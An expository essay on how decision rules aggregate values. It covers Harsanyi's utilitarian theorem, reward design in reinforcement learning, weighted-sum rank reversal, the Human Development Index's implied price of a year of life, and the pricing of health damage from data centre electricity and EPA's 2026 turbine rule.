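Sen questioned whether the numbers measure welfare at all. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that John Broome calls this "the standard objection". Suppose Ben is indifferent between ten more years of life for certain and a coin toss between thirty years and immediate death. If thirty years has utility 1 and death has utility 0, ten years has utility 0.5. This could be because ten years is half as good for Ben as thirty. It could also be because he dislikes gambling with death, even though every year is equally good and ten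 years is therefore only a third as good as thirty. In the second case, Sen argued, Harsanyi has added up numbers that predict choices under risk, but has not shown that anyone should add up welfare.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer with a proof about an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by adding up people's welfare, as Bentham did. If the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries without breaking Harsanyi's premises, the welfare numbers must be utilities of the kind that the axioms produce. Anyone else who accepts the premises then ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of those same numbers, though the weights may still be unequal.

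The conclusion depends on the "if". Suppose each of Ben's years is equally good. An observer who ranks options by average welfare prefers the coin toss (worth 1/2) to the ten certain years (worth 1/3). Ben is indifferent between them, so if nobody else is affected, the observer violates premise 3. A follower of Bentham who thinks Ben's welfare is separate from his caution has no reason to grant the assumption.

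Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" were too vague to settle whether ten years is a half or a third as good as thirty. The axioms make the meaning precise, so the disagreement with Sen is mostly about how to use a word. If that is right, an analyst may still choose either measure, but the choice changes who gets treated, and an allocator that counts years equally will take gambles with Ben's life that Ben would refuse.

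### A fair chance

The economist Peter Diamond attacked premise 2. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal claims to one donated liver, and it is equally good whichever of them gets it. By independence, tossing a coin is then as good as giving the liver to Ana. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots.

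Harsanyi denied that lotteries make an allocation fairer. He argued that society should be at least as rational as its members, so the independence axiom applies to it too. He added that people have already been through "the great biological lottery produced by nature", and asked why, if official lotteries improve on it, we should not also use genetic engineering to reshuffle everyone's genes at random.

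Epstein and Segal reply that a second lottery adds nothing if society takes account of the first. In their example, two people want one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it. There are also two units of money, and either person values one unit at 2 and both together at 3. Society maximises the product of the two people's expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7.

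After the toss, the winner is due 12 and the loser 2, for a product of 24. Giving all the money to the loser would raise the product to 10 times 3, or 30, so a society that recalculated from scratch would abandon its plan. Epstein and Segal argue that it should instead adjust its formula to account for the chance the loser has already had. The agent in the money pump escaped in a similar way, by remembering what it had turned down.

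Another answer is to keep Harsanyi's sum but describe the outcomes in more detail. "Ana gets the liver after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Ana gets the liver because the surgeon picked her", and being treated fairly can be part of what is good for Ben. This makes the theorem harder to test, since a defender can redescribe almost any awkward case in this way.

### Why throughput gets no weight of its own

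Epstein and Segal replace the sum with a formula in which one person's weight depends on how others fare. But their formula, like Harsanyi's, contains only individuals' utilities. They point out that this follows from one part of premise 3: if two options are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall.

This rules out some common objective functions. Suppose a government adds up everyone's welfare and then adds a bonus for every million answers the country's chatbots produce. Each person would be equally well off under two plans, but one also produces a billion answers that nobody reads. That plan scores higher, though it is better for no one. With a large enough bonus, it would score higher even if it made everybody slightly worse off. Under Harsanyi's premises, the separate weight on throughput must therefore be zero.

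Throughput still matters for its effects on people. For example, quicker answers may help a nurse treat more patients. In the two-site formula, the cost of electricity counts because a lower bill leaves more money for the company's customers or shareholders, and carbon dioxide counts because it contributes to heatwaves, floods and failed harvests that harm people now and later.

Counting the same effect twice can change the decision. Suppose electricity costs $70 per MWh at site E and $85 at site F, and its emissions do $20 of damage to people per MWh at E and $10 at F. The totals are $90 for E and $95 for F, so E is better if a dollar means the same to everyone. A company that also adds a "sustainability" penalty equal to the same climate damage gets $110 for E and $105 for F. It moves its computing job to F, which leaves people $5 per MWh worse off overall.

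A carbon penalty isn't always double counting. If the $20 leaves out deaths from heat, an extra term may be a crude but reasonable way to include them. The test for any such term is to name the harm or benefit it represents and check whether the sum already includes it. If there is none to name, the term counts something that makes no one better or worse off.

Some philosophers think that some goods matter even if they make no one better off. In 1903 G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that no one will ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and judged it better that the beautiful one should exist. In 1973 Richard Routley described the last person on Earth, who destroys every other living thing before dying. If the animals die painlessly and had no welfare worth having ahead of them, nobody is worse off, yet many people think the destruction is wrong. Some people also value knowledge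 in this way, and think it would be a loss if the only copy of a great proof burned, even if no one was ever going to read it.

People who hold such views must reject premise 3, which they can do without contradicting themselves. They must then sometimes prefer an option that is worse for every individual, if it saves enough forest or yields enough knowledge, and some will accept that. But their view supports fewer extra weights than it might seem to. Hardly anyone thinks that throughput is good in itself, or that a tonne of carbon dioxide is bad apart from its effects. If an ancient forest has value of its own, the formula needs a term for the forest, and carbon enters through its effect on the trees. Similarly, a computing cluster's discoveries, though not its running time, might deserve their own weight.

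The forest term can count people's concern for the forest twice. Suppose a man would gladly give up $100 to preserve a forest he will never visit. If the individual utilities represent preferences, as Harsanyi intended, they already include his concern, so a separate term should cover only the value the forest has apart from anyone's concern for it.

### The reward hypothesis

Engineers face the same question when they train AI systems by reinforcement learning. After each step, the system receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system to collect as much reward as possible over time. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that anything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of such rewards.

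In 2021 Sutton, David Silver and two colleagues went further in *Reward Is Enough*, arguing that intelligence and its related abilities could arise from maximising reward. For example, a squirrel that gets as much food as possible needs sight, memory and some way of planning for winter. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied the next year in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*. They argued that agents with several conflicting goals need a separate reward for each, and that building powerful AI around a single number risks unsafe behaviour. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because maximising a single number might produce intelligence even if that number is a bad summary of what people want.

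Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals satisfy Sutton's hypothesis. They treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. If the ranking obeys the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a suitable reward exists, but it may depend on the whole history. A suitable reward that depends only on the latest step exists if and only if the ranking obeys those four axioms and a fifth. Under the fifth axiom, adding the same first step to two histories may weaken the preference between them by some factor from 0 to 1, but may not reverse it.

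The fifth axiom excludes some ordinary goals. For example, a gardener may want a robot to water a plant exactly once. On a single visit, watering is better than not watering. But if the robot has just watered the plant, not watering is better, so the earlier step has reversed the preference, which the axiom forbids. Letting the robot observe whether the soil is wet fixes this, because the reward can then depend on it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, found that a plain sum of rewards needs a stronger axiom, under which a first step can't weaken a later preference either.

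Conflicts between goals are harder to fix. Bowling and colleagues discuss a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Its designers could keep three separate rewards, which can express goals that a single reward can't, but any such goal violates at least one of the axioms.

Constraints can also violate the axioms. Suppose the regulator's limit of $35 of health damage per MWh applies to a plan's average damage, and the company picks the cheapest plan allowed. Site D meets the limit and A doesn't, so D ranks higher. Now suppose the company instead chooses between two coin tosses, one between A and B and the other between D and B. The first averages $30 of damage and $70 in electricity costs per MWh, and the second averages $21 and $76. Both are within the limit, so the toss with A ranks higher because it is cheaper. Mixing in B has reversed the ranking, which independence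 forbids. Defenders of the axioms can take this as a reason to distrust limits on averages, but the regulator can distrust independence instead.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a designer who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without incomparability or incommensurability. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that human values do not meet this condition, so no utility function can capture them completely. Spizzirri does not think that using several rewards solves the problem, because the system must still settle on one policy when it acts, and it can do so only by weighing the values, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person.

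The dilemma is real, but an arbitrary choice is less damaging than Spizzirri suggests. If a system rejects site C and then picks either A or B, its choice is consistent with everything the defensible scores agree on. Deciding which scores are defensible is the harder task.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) would limit learned rewards to narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a common scale. Driving an airport taxi may well be such a task. The taxi's designers can accept all five axioms without misgivings, but the reward they write will then determine how much extra crash risk the taxi takes to arrive a minute sooner.

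## What a weight commits its author to

The engineers who build such a taxi may never have decided how much extra crash risk saving a minute is worth. Wang notes that much research on planning software looks for ranges of weights that keep a car reliable in varied driving conditions, and that no one claims the results are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. It is also impossible to work out the car's exchange rate between safety and speed from the weights alone.

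### The same weights at two prices

Suppose a hospital must choose between two plans for running its computers. Plan A gives priority to software that spots early signs of sepsis. It saves 10 lives a year and runs 50 other jobs an hour. Plan B saves 8 lives a year and runs 100 other jobs an hour. The managers agree that lives matter more than throughput, so they give lives a weight of 0.6 and throughput a weight of 0.4.

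Lives and jobs have no common unit, so the managers first rescale each goal to run from 0 to 1 (normalisation). On each goal, the worst plan gets 0, the best gets 1, and any others get proportional scores in between. Each of the two plans here is best on one goal and worst on the other. Overall, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, so A ranks first.

Then someone adds plan C, the hospital's old system, which saves no lives and runs 50 other jobs an hour. C is no better than A on anything, so nobody would choose it. But the scale for lives now runs from 0 to 10 instead of from 8 to 10.

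| Plan | Lives saved | Jobs per hour | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 8 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| C | 0 | 50 | – | 0 |

B now wins, although A, B and the weights are all the same as before. Decision analysts call this rank reversal.

Adding C reverses the ranking of A and B because it changes the exchange rate between lives and jobs. Without C, the weight of 0.6 is spread over a range of 2 lives, or 0.3 per life, and the weight of 0.4 over a range of 50 jobs an hour, or 0.008 per job. One life is therefore worth 37.5 jobs an hour. With C, the 0.6 is spread over 10 lives, and the rate falls to 7.5. A saves two more lives than B but completes 50 fewer jobs an hour, or 25 fewer per life saved, so A ranks first at any rate above 25 and B at any rate below it.

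A weight on a rescaled goal measures how much it matters to move from the bottom of the scale to the top. Saving two people is very different from saving ten, so there's no reason to expect the same weight to fit both. To keep the trade-off rate at 37.5 after C arrives, the managers would have to raise the weight on lives from 0.6 to about 0.88.

Whoever draws up the shortlist can therefore change the result without changing the weights. Adding a plan that saves nobody but runs 450 jobs an hour raises the value of a life to 60 jobs an hour, and A wins again. The new plan comes last of the three serious candidates.

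Other ways of rescaling don't remove the problem. If the managers divide each goal by its highest value, B beats A by 0.88 to 0.8 even before C is added. Fixing the top and bottom of each scale in advance does prevent rank reversal, but the chosen limits then determine how much throughput a life is worth. If lives run from 0 to 10, a throughput scale from 0 to 100 makes a life worth 15 jobs an hour, and B wins. A scale from 0 to 200 makes it worth 30, and A wins.

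The managers could avoid all this by writing down the exchange rate in the original units, for example "We will give up one life a year for 30 jobs an hour." Signing that sentence would be uncomfortable, but people could at least argue about it. The weights "Lives 60%, throughput 40%" sound more humane, but they are compatible with almost any exchange rate between lives and jobs.

### Compromises that never win

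No weight on health could make site D win in the two-site example, and a simpler case shows why. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two goals. If the first goal has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, the plans' totals are 10*w*, 4 and 10(1 − *w*). At least one weight is 0.5 or more, so the first or third plan always totals at least 5, and the balanced plan can never win even though it is Pareto-optimal.

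On a graph with one goal on each axis, the points that a weighted sum treats as equally good lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The optimiser in effect moves this line outwards and chooses the last plan it touches. The balanced plan lies inside the line that joins the two extremes, so at any slope the moving line passes it before reaching one of them, and the optimiser never chooses it.

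In 1997 the applied mathematicians Indraneel Das and John Dennis used this kind of geometry to explain why weighted sums miss every part of a Pareto front (the set of Pareto-optimal options) that curves inwards. They also explained why evenly spaced weights often find options bunched together, even on a front that curves outwards. An engineer who tries weights from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 on the three plans will see the winner jump from one extreme to the other at 0.5, and could easily conclude that no compromise exists.

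Whether this is a defect depends on what the numbers measure. Suppose they are lives saved in two towns, and the plans are three places to put an ambulance station. A station at either extreme saves 10 people in total, and one between the towns saves 8. Someone who thinks only the total matters will say it is correct that the sum rules out the middle site. Someone who also cares how the benefit is shared will disagree, and will need a different formula because no weights express their view.

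The defence is weaker when the goals are lives and throughput, because the two have no natural total and the hospital's ten-thousandth job is unlikely to be worth the same fraction of a life as its first.

Analysts can also look at outcomes before anyone picks a weight. Wang describes work by Bertsimas and colleagues, who used US registry data to simulate hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers. For each rule they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance, and how transplants were spread across levels of severity. The results show which rules are worse than some alternative on every measure, and policymakers choose among the rest. A balanced rule can remain among these even if no weighted sum of the outcomes would pick it.

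### How much one goal can make up for another

In a weighted sum with a fixed exchange rate, a large enough gain on one goal makes up for any loss on another. Suppose the hospital's managers count one life as equal to 7.5 jobs an hour. A plan that saves nobody then beats A if it runs more than 125 jobs an hour. The managers may have considered that rate only while comparing A with B, where two lives were at stake, but the same rate applies when ten are at stake.

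Rescaling each measure to the range of the available plans can hide this. If somebody proposes a plan that saves nobody and runs a million jobs an hour, the throughput scale stretches, the exchange rate for one life jumps to about 150,000 jobs an hour, and A still scores highest. The managers might think their weights protect lives, when in fact the exchange rate has changed.

One alternative is to multiply the goals instead of adding them. Plan A then scores 10 times 50, or 500, and a plan that saves nobody scores zero however many jobs it runs. The exchange rate between lives and jobs is no longer fixed. For small changes, one life counts for as many jobs an hour as throughput divided by lives saved, which is 5 at plan A but 500 at a plan that saves one person and runs 500 jobs an hour. Multiplying also avoids the problem with units, because counting jobs per minute instead of per hour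 divides every score by 60 and doesn't change the ranking. The balanced plan from the previous example ranks first under this method, with a score of 16, while both extremes score zero.

But multiplying the two quantities rules out compensation only when one of them is zero. A plan that saves one life and runs 501 jobs an hour beats A, even though it saves nine fewer lives.

Ranking plans by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. The logarithm is concave, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Square roots are concave too, but flatten more slowly. A third option is to cap what throughput can contribute, as the table's last column does by adding lives/10 to *T*/(*T* + 50), where *T* is jobs per hour. The second term approaches 1 as *T* grows but never reaches it.

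| Lives saved | Weighted sum (7.5 per life) | Product | Sum of square roots | Throughput with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65 | 63 | 55 | 117 |
| 5 | 88 | 100 | 64 | no amount |
| 1 | 118 | 500 | 85 | no amount |
| 0 | 125 | no amount | 105 | no amount |

Each entry is the number of jobs an hour that a plan must run to score as well as A. The four formulas start with different trade-off rates between lives and throughput, so the pattern down each column matters more than the differences across a row. With square roots, 105 jobs an hour still make up for the loss of all ten lives, so diminishing returns aren't enough to limit compensation. Compensation is limited only if throughput's contribution has a ceiling, or if the score for lives falls without bound as lives approach zero, as a logarithm does.

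The product's protection also depends on what counts as zero. Suppose sepsis threatens 100 patients a year and 90 of them survive under any plan. If the managers count survivors instead of lives saved, A scores 100 times 50, or 5,000. The same people live and die under either count, but a plan that saves nobody no longer scores zero, because it has 90 survivors, and it overtakes A at 56 jobs an hour.

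### The price of a year of life in the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ran into these problems with its Human Development Index (HDI), which has ranked countries since 1990 by life expectancy, schooling and income. The *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out the calculation. UNDP scores life expectancy on a scale from 20 to 85 years and income per person on a logarithmic scale from $100 to $75,000, so a doubling of income counts the same at any level below the maximum. The HDI is the geometric mean of the health, education and income scores, which is the cube root of their product. In 2023 Benin scored 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, which gave it an HDI of 0.515.

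The education score is itself a plain average of two measures. UNDP divides adults' average years of completed schooling by 15, the highest average it projected for 2025, and children's expected years of schooling by 18, roughly the number needed for a master's degree. As a result, one year of adults' schooling counts as much as 1.2 years of children's expected schooling, though UNDP chose 15 and 18 for reasons unrelated to that exchange rate.

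Until 2010 UNDP used the arithmetic mean for the three main scores too. Critics objected that this made the scores perfect substitutes, so a gain in one offset an equal loss in another, however low the second already was. Switching to the geometric mean answered that objection, but it also changed how much extra income offsets the loss of a year of life in the index.

Martin Ravallion, an economist who then directed development research at the World Bank, calculated the new price. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, defined it as the extra income per person that would keep a country's HDI the same if life expectancy fell by one year. The same method works on Benin's 2023 figures:

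1. Life expectancy in Benin is 60.8 years, which is 40.8 above the minimum. Losing a year therefore cuts the health score by 1/40.8, or about 2.5%.
2. To keep the product the same, the income score must rise by about 2.5%.
3. The income score is proportional to the natural logarithm of income divided by $100. Income is $3,806, so the logarithm is 3.64, and 2.5% of that is about 0.09.
4. A rise of 0.09 in the logarithm means about 9% more income, or roughly $340.

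For small changes, the price of a year is *Y* × ln(*Y*/100) / (*L* − 20), where *Y* is income per person and *L* is life expectancy. The limits therefore affect the price too. UNDP set the minimum life expectancy at 20 because no country in the twentieth century had a lower one. With a minimum of zero, the price of a year in Benin would fall to about $230.

Ravallion found that the 2010 index valued a year of life at about $9,000 in the richest countries, $5.51 in Liberia and $0.51 in Zimbabwe. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per person and shortened the average life by a year would have counted as progress in human development. The value of a year of life was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times higher.

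The value of a year of life was so low in Zimbabwe because the country's recorded income was barely above the minimum on the scale. Its income score was close to zero, so an extra 51 cents raised that score by the same percentage as an extra year of life raised the health score. The formula was designed to stop countries from neglecting their weakest dimension, but in Zimbabwe's case it made income nearly all that counted. Under a plain average with the 2025 limits, a year of life would be worth about 10% of income in every country, or around $390 in Benin. Ravallion calculated that the switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries.

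The distortion sometimes made the implied price too high. Ravallion (2012) found in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the new index valued an extra year of schooling at many times what that year adds to earnings.

### Does an index of capabilities have prices?

Francisco Rodriguez, who led research at the UNDP office that produces the index, defended the new formula in *What the New Human Development Index tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning the conditions people have for building a meaningful life, rather than welfare, so its exchange rates don't express the value of anything. Income helps with food, clothing and shelter, but adds very little once people have them. On this reading, the gap of 17,000 to 1 mostly reflects how little another dollar does for capabilities in a rich country.

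Rodriguez also gave a reason for dropping the plain average. A country that has just been through an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than before, and the old formula couldn't express that.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that if the index's trade-offs are irrelevant, it makes no sense for UNDP to reject the old formula for assuming perfect substitution, because that is a complaint about trade-offs. He accepted the complaint, but pointed out that other formulas would have addressed it. He favoured one proposed by the economist Satya Chakravarty.

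Ravallion has the stronger argument. Calling the total "capabilities" instead of "welfare" changes what it measures, but someone still has to defend the claim that Zimbabweans with 52 cents more and a year less to live have greater capabilities. The HIV example doesn't do much to answer him either. The geometric mean raises the price of a year of life when life expectancy falls, but in Zimbabwe, which had been through one of the world's worst HIV epidemics, the price was still 51 cents.

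Rodriguez is right, though, that a difference in dollar prices needn't mean the index counts some people's lives for less. A dollar does more for a poor person, so an extra year of life can be worth fewer dollars in a poor country even if it counts the same everywhere. Under the old formula, an extra year added the same amount to every country's score, but under the new one it adds about 0.0042 to Benin's HDI and 0.0047 to Kuwait's, based on the figures in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025).

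Some people would accept even that difference. In *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*, Fleurbaey and Ponthiere describe a conflict between two intuitions. One is that an extra year of life is worth the same wherever a person lives. The other is that its value depends on what the person can do with it, so a year in better conditions is worth more. Adding the scores follows the first intuition, and multiplying them follows the second. UNDP had to choose between the two when it chose a formula, whether or not it meant to.

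*The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's formula gives more sensible exchange rates than the HDI but less sensible rankings of countries, and develops an index meant to avoid both faults. So checking a formula's exchange rates can reveal that it is bad but isn't enough to show that it is good.

UNDP still used the geometric mean in 2025. The price it implies for a year of life is no longer so startling in a country like Benin, whose income is far above the $100 minimum, but it is still lower than in Kuwait, where the same arithmetic gives about $5,900. Income above $75,000 per person adds nothing to the score, so in the nine countries that had passed that limit in 2023, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore, no amount of extra income can make up for a fall in life expectancy.

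UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the global index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. That is the slowest progress on record outside the pandemic years. In Benin, under the 2025 formula, a rise of 0.001 could mean three more months of life expectancy, or $80 more income per person and no improvement in health.

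## Dollars as the common unit: pricing the health effects of AI's electricity

US regulators deliberately price the risk of death, whereas UNDP never set out to price a year of life. The regulators' figure also matters outside government, because a company that wants to count illness and death alongside its electricity bill, as in the two-site example, first needs them expressed in dollars. Deaths usually make up most of the total health cost, so the result depends heavily on the value of a statistical life (VSL).

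### The value of a statistical life

Suppose a town has 100,000 residents, and cleaner air would lower each resident's risk of dying next year by 1 in 100,000. On average that would prevent one death, although nobody can know whose. If each resident would pay $100 for the improvement, the town would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. Dividing one resident's $100 by the 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk gives the same answer.

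The example follows one in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a set of questions and answers from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The VSL only describes how people trade money against small risks. The EPA stresses that it isn't what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The residents who would pay $100 each wouldn't agree to die for $10 million, and few of them could raise that sum to save themselves.

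Most estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers and pays $1,000 more each year, the workers who choose it accept $10 million per expected death. Other estimates come from surveys that ask people what they would pay for more safety. EPA (2024) recommends a VSL of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, derived from 21 wage estimates and five survey estimates that range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. All of them date from between 1974 and 1991, and the agency admits that people's attitudes to risk and income may have changed since.

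The US Department of Transportation (DOT) uses a higher figure than EPA. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Part of the gap between the agencies comes from inflation and income growth, but DOT's figure for 2022, $12.5 million, was about 17% above EPA's.

EPA applies its figure whatever the age, health or income of the people at risk. A death that pollution brings forward by a few months therefore counts as much as the death of a child. (Quality-adjusted life-years, which count how much life people lose, treat the two very differently.)

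The name "value of a statistical life" (VSL) also causes trouble. In 2010 EPA proposed reporting the value of a "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying, instead. A VSL of $10.7 million becomes $10.70 per person, which sounds much less like the price of a life, though the arithmetic is the same. The agency's science advisers supported a new name, and according to The Regulatory Review's *New Recommendations for Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions*, they also wanted values that fit the specific risk each rule would reduce. The 2024 guidelines kept the old name and the single value.

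### From electricity to deaths

In the 2026 version of their paper, Han and colleagues trace the health effects of US data centres in five steps:

1. They divide the grid into 14 regions and work out what share of each region's electricity goes to data centres.
2. They attribute the same share of the emissions from the region's power plants to data centres, and add the exhaust of the centres' diesel backup generators. The main pollutants are fine particles (PM2.5), sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides (NOx). The two gases can turn into fine particles in the air, and NOx also helps to form ozone.
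3. An EPA model called COBRA estimates how far the wind carries the pollution and how much of it reaches each county.
4. COBRA converts the pollution into deaths, heart attacks, asthma symptoms and other outcomes, using results from epidemiology. On the lower of its two estimates, an extra microgram of fine particles per cubic metre of air raises the death rate by about 0.6%. On the higher one, the rise is about 1.1%.
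5. COBRA multiplies the number of cases of each outcome by a dollar value and adds up the results.

In a hypothetical county, 10,000 people die in an ordinary year, and generating electricity for a new data centre adds 0.01 micrograms of fine particles to each cubic metre of air. The model predicts 0.6 to 1.1 extra deaths a year, valued at about $7 million to $12 million using EPA's VSL. Nobody could detect one extra death among 10,000, so the prediction relies on a pattern that researchers found by comparing much larger differences in pollution. That pattern may or may not hold for tiny differences.

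### Scheduling computing jobs by their health cost

Once health damage has a price per unit of electricity, a scheduler can take it into account when it decides where to run computing jobs. Han and colleagues call this health-informed computing. For each data centre *i* at each time *t*, the formula adds three costs and multiplies them by the energy used there, *w*:

(electricity price + health cost + carbon price × carbon emitted) × *w*

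The scheduler minimises the total cost of electricity, health damage and carbon over all the data centres. This is the two-site formula with health at full weight and an extra term for carbon. If a megawatt-hour costs $60, does $50 of health damage and emits 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide priced at $50 a ton, it adds $130 to the total.

The general version of the model leaves latency out of the sum and treats it as a constraint, so the scheduler may consider only plans that return answers fast enough. The scheduler can accept more illness if electricity is cheap enough, but it can't accept a late answer, however much that would improve health. Critics of pricing want health to have this kind of protection.

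The researchers tested the idea on a large technology company's 13 US data-centre locations, based on its electricity use in 2023. They let each site use up to 1.5 times its usual energy and required all the work to get done, but set no latency limit. The health prices changed every five minutes and were based only on deaths.

| What the scheduler minimises | Health cost ($ million) | Electricity ($ million) | Carbon (million tons) |
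|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the company's actual pattern) | 393 | 757 | 6.60 |
| Electricity cost | 416 | 715 | 6.67 |
| Carbon | 404 | 766 | 6.12 |
| Health cost | 290 | 741 | 6.54 |
| Electricity and health cost | 292 | 734 | 6.51 |
| Electricity, health and carbon at $200 a ton | 306 | 732 | 6.36 |

Without a carbon price, counting health as well as electricity when deciding where to run jobs lowers the health cost by 26%, from $393 million to $292 million. The electricity bill and carbon emissions also fall. However, a company could use the same flexibility only to save money, which would cut its electricity bill further, to $715 million. Compared with that plan, protecting health costs the company about $19 million more and avoids $124 million of health damage, or about 15 cents per dollar of damage avoided.

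The recommendation is therefore not very sensitive to the VSL. Because these health costs include only deaths, they are proportional to the VSL, which could be 80% lower without making the cheapest plan better than the plan chosen with health costs included. Even with health costs counted in full, switching to the plan with the lowest health cost isn't justified, because it would add $8 million to the electricity bill to avoid another $2 million of damage.

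Minimising carbon alone makes health damage 2.8% higher than under the company's actual pattern. A ton of carbon dioxide has about the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but a ton of fine particles does far more harm upwind of a city than upwind of an empty plain. Among the company's sites, those with lower-carbon electricity tended to have slightly higher health costs, so a company can't assume that its climate policy also protects health.

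### National totals and the counties downwind

Han and colleagues estimate that US data centres caused between 320 and 546 deaths in 2023, with a middle estimate of 433. They put the total health cost at $6.7 billion, or about $47 per household, which was 1.3% of the health cost of all the fuel that power stations, factories and buildings burned. For 2028, they project a cost of $11.7 billion if demand for computing grows slowly. If it grows fast, they project $20.9 billion, with about 1,300 deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. The health cost of data centres would therefore rise by 75% to 213% in five years, compared with 17% for fuel burning as a whole.

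The health cost per household varies widely between counties. In the worst-affected county it is roughly $330 a year, about seven times the national average and 200 times the cost in the least affected county. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal-fired power stations help supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia. The researchers also calculated that if an Arizona chip factory were in Ohio instead, with the same emissions and electricity use, its annual health cost would rise from $26–39 million to $94–156 million.

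A scheduler that minimises the national total of health damage gives a dollar of damage the same weight whether it falls on a county that already has the worst air or on one with almost no pollution. If it moves jobs from one site to another, people downwind of the power stations supplying the second site breathe dirtier air, even if the national total falls by a quarter.

The researchers warn that COBRA is a quick screening tool and that its emissions forecasts reflect the regulations of May 2018. They assumed that backup generators emit 10% of what their permits allow; in Virginia, the actual figure for 2023 was about 7%. They left out chip and server manufacturing, so the national totals may be too low. The deaths are predictions from a model, and nobody could trace any of them to a particular data centre. The researchers present the scheduling test as an illustration and take no position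 on building more data centres.

### The 2026 turbine rule

While these researchers were pricing the health effects of computing, EPA dropped such prices from a regulation. The regulation, published in January 2026, sets new emission limits for gas turbines, which burn gas to generate electricity. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) lists data centres among the users of these turbines. *EPA scales back power plant standards amid AI push* (Reilly, 2026) describes new gas-fired plants as key to data centre expansion.

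Under the previous administration, EPA had proposed much stricter limits. Many new turbines would have needed selective catalytic reduction, a system that uses ammonia to remove NOx from the exhaust. EPA (2024) valued the proposal's health benefits up to 2032 at $200 million or $670 million, depending on which epidemiological studies it used. Ozone accounts for most of the gap, at $43 million in the lower estimate and $360 million in the higher one.

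News coverage mostly repeated the larger figure. For example, Reilly (2026), *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, mentions benefits of up to $670 million. But the proposal would also do some harm, because some of the ammonia escapes and forms fine particles, and the energy the equipment uses raises carbon emissions.

| Proposal of 2024, millions of 2023 dollars | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
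|---|---|---|
| Health benefit of less NOx | 195 | 674 |
| Harm from ammonia and carbon dioxide | −88 | −169 |
| Cost to turbine owners | −166 | −166 |
| Net benefit (rounded) | −59 | 340 |

The strict proposal therefore failed a cost-benefit test on one estimate and passed it comfortably on the other.

The final rule requires catalytic reduction only for large turbines that run much of the time. EPA expects it to cut NOx by 15 to 296 tons in 2032, compared with 2,659 tons under the proposal. Emissions could rise slightly in each of the five years before 2032. The agency calculates that the rule will save the industry $34 million to $87 million, but it gives no dollar figure for the health effects of fine particles and ozone.

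EPA says its earlier practice gave the public "a false sense of precision" about these benefits. It lists uncertainties in the epidemiology, the valuation of deaths and the discount rate, and argues that these have grown as the air has become cleaner. It particularly objects to estimates that multiply tons of pollution by an average benefit per ton, because the harm from a ton depends on the weather, the chemistry of the air and who lives downwind. EPA will keep counting emissions in tons, and will return to dollar estimates once it is confident enough in the modelling.

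The objection to averages has some merit. In 2024 EPA had no value per ton for turbines, so it used the one for industrial boilers instead. Using the value for power stations changed the two estimates to $150 million and $750 million. In an earlier comparison, the per-ton method came within 30% of full air quality models for fine particles in four scenarios and within 60% in a fifth. Simple methods like this did worse for NOx than for other pollutants. EPA acknowledged "substantial uncertainty" in its 2024 analysis for these reasons.

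When errors are that large, publishing a wide range is better than publishing nothing. EPA didn't know how many of the most efficient large turbines companies would build, so it assumed between two and four every five years and reported the resulting range of savings for the industry.

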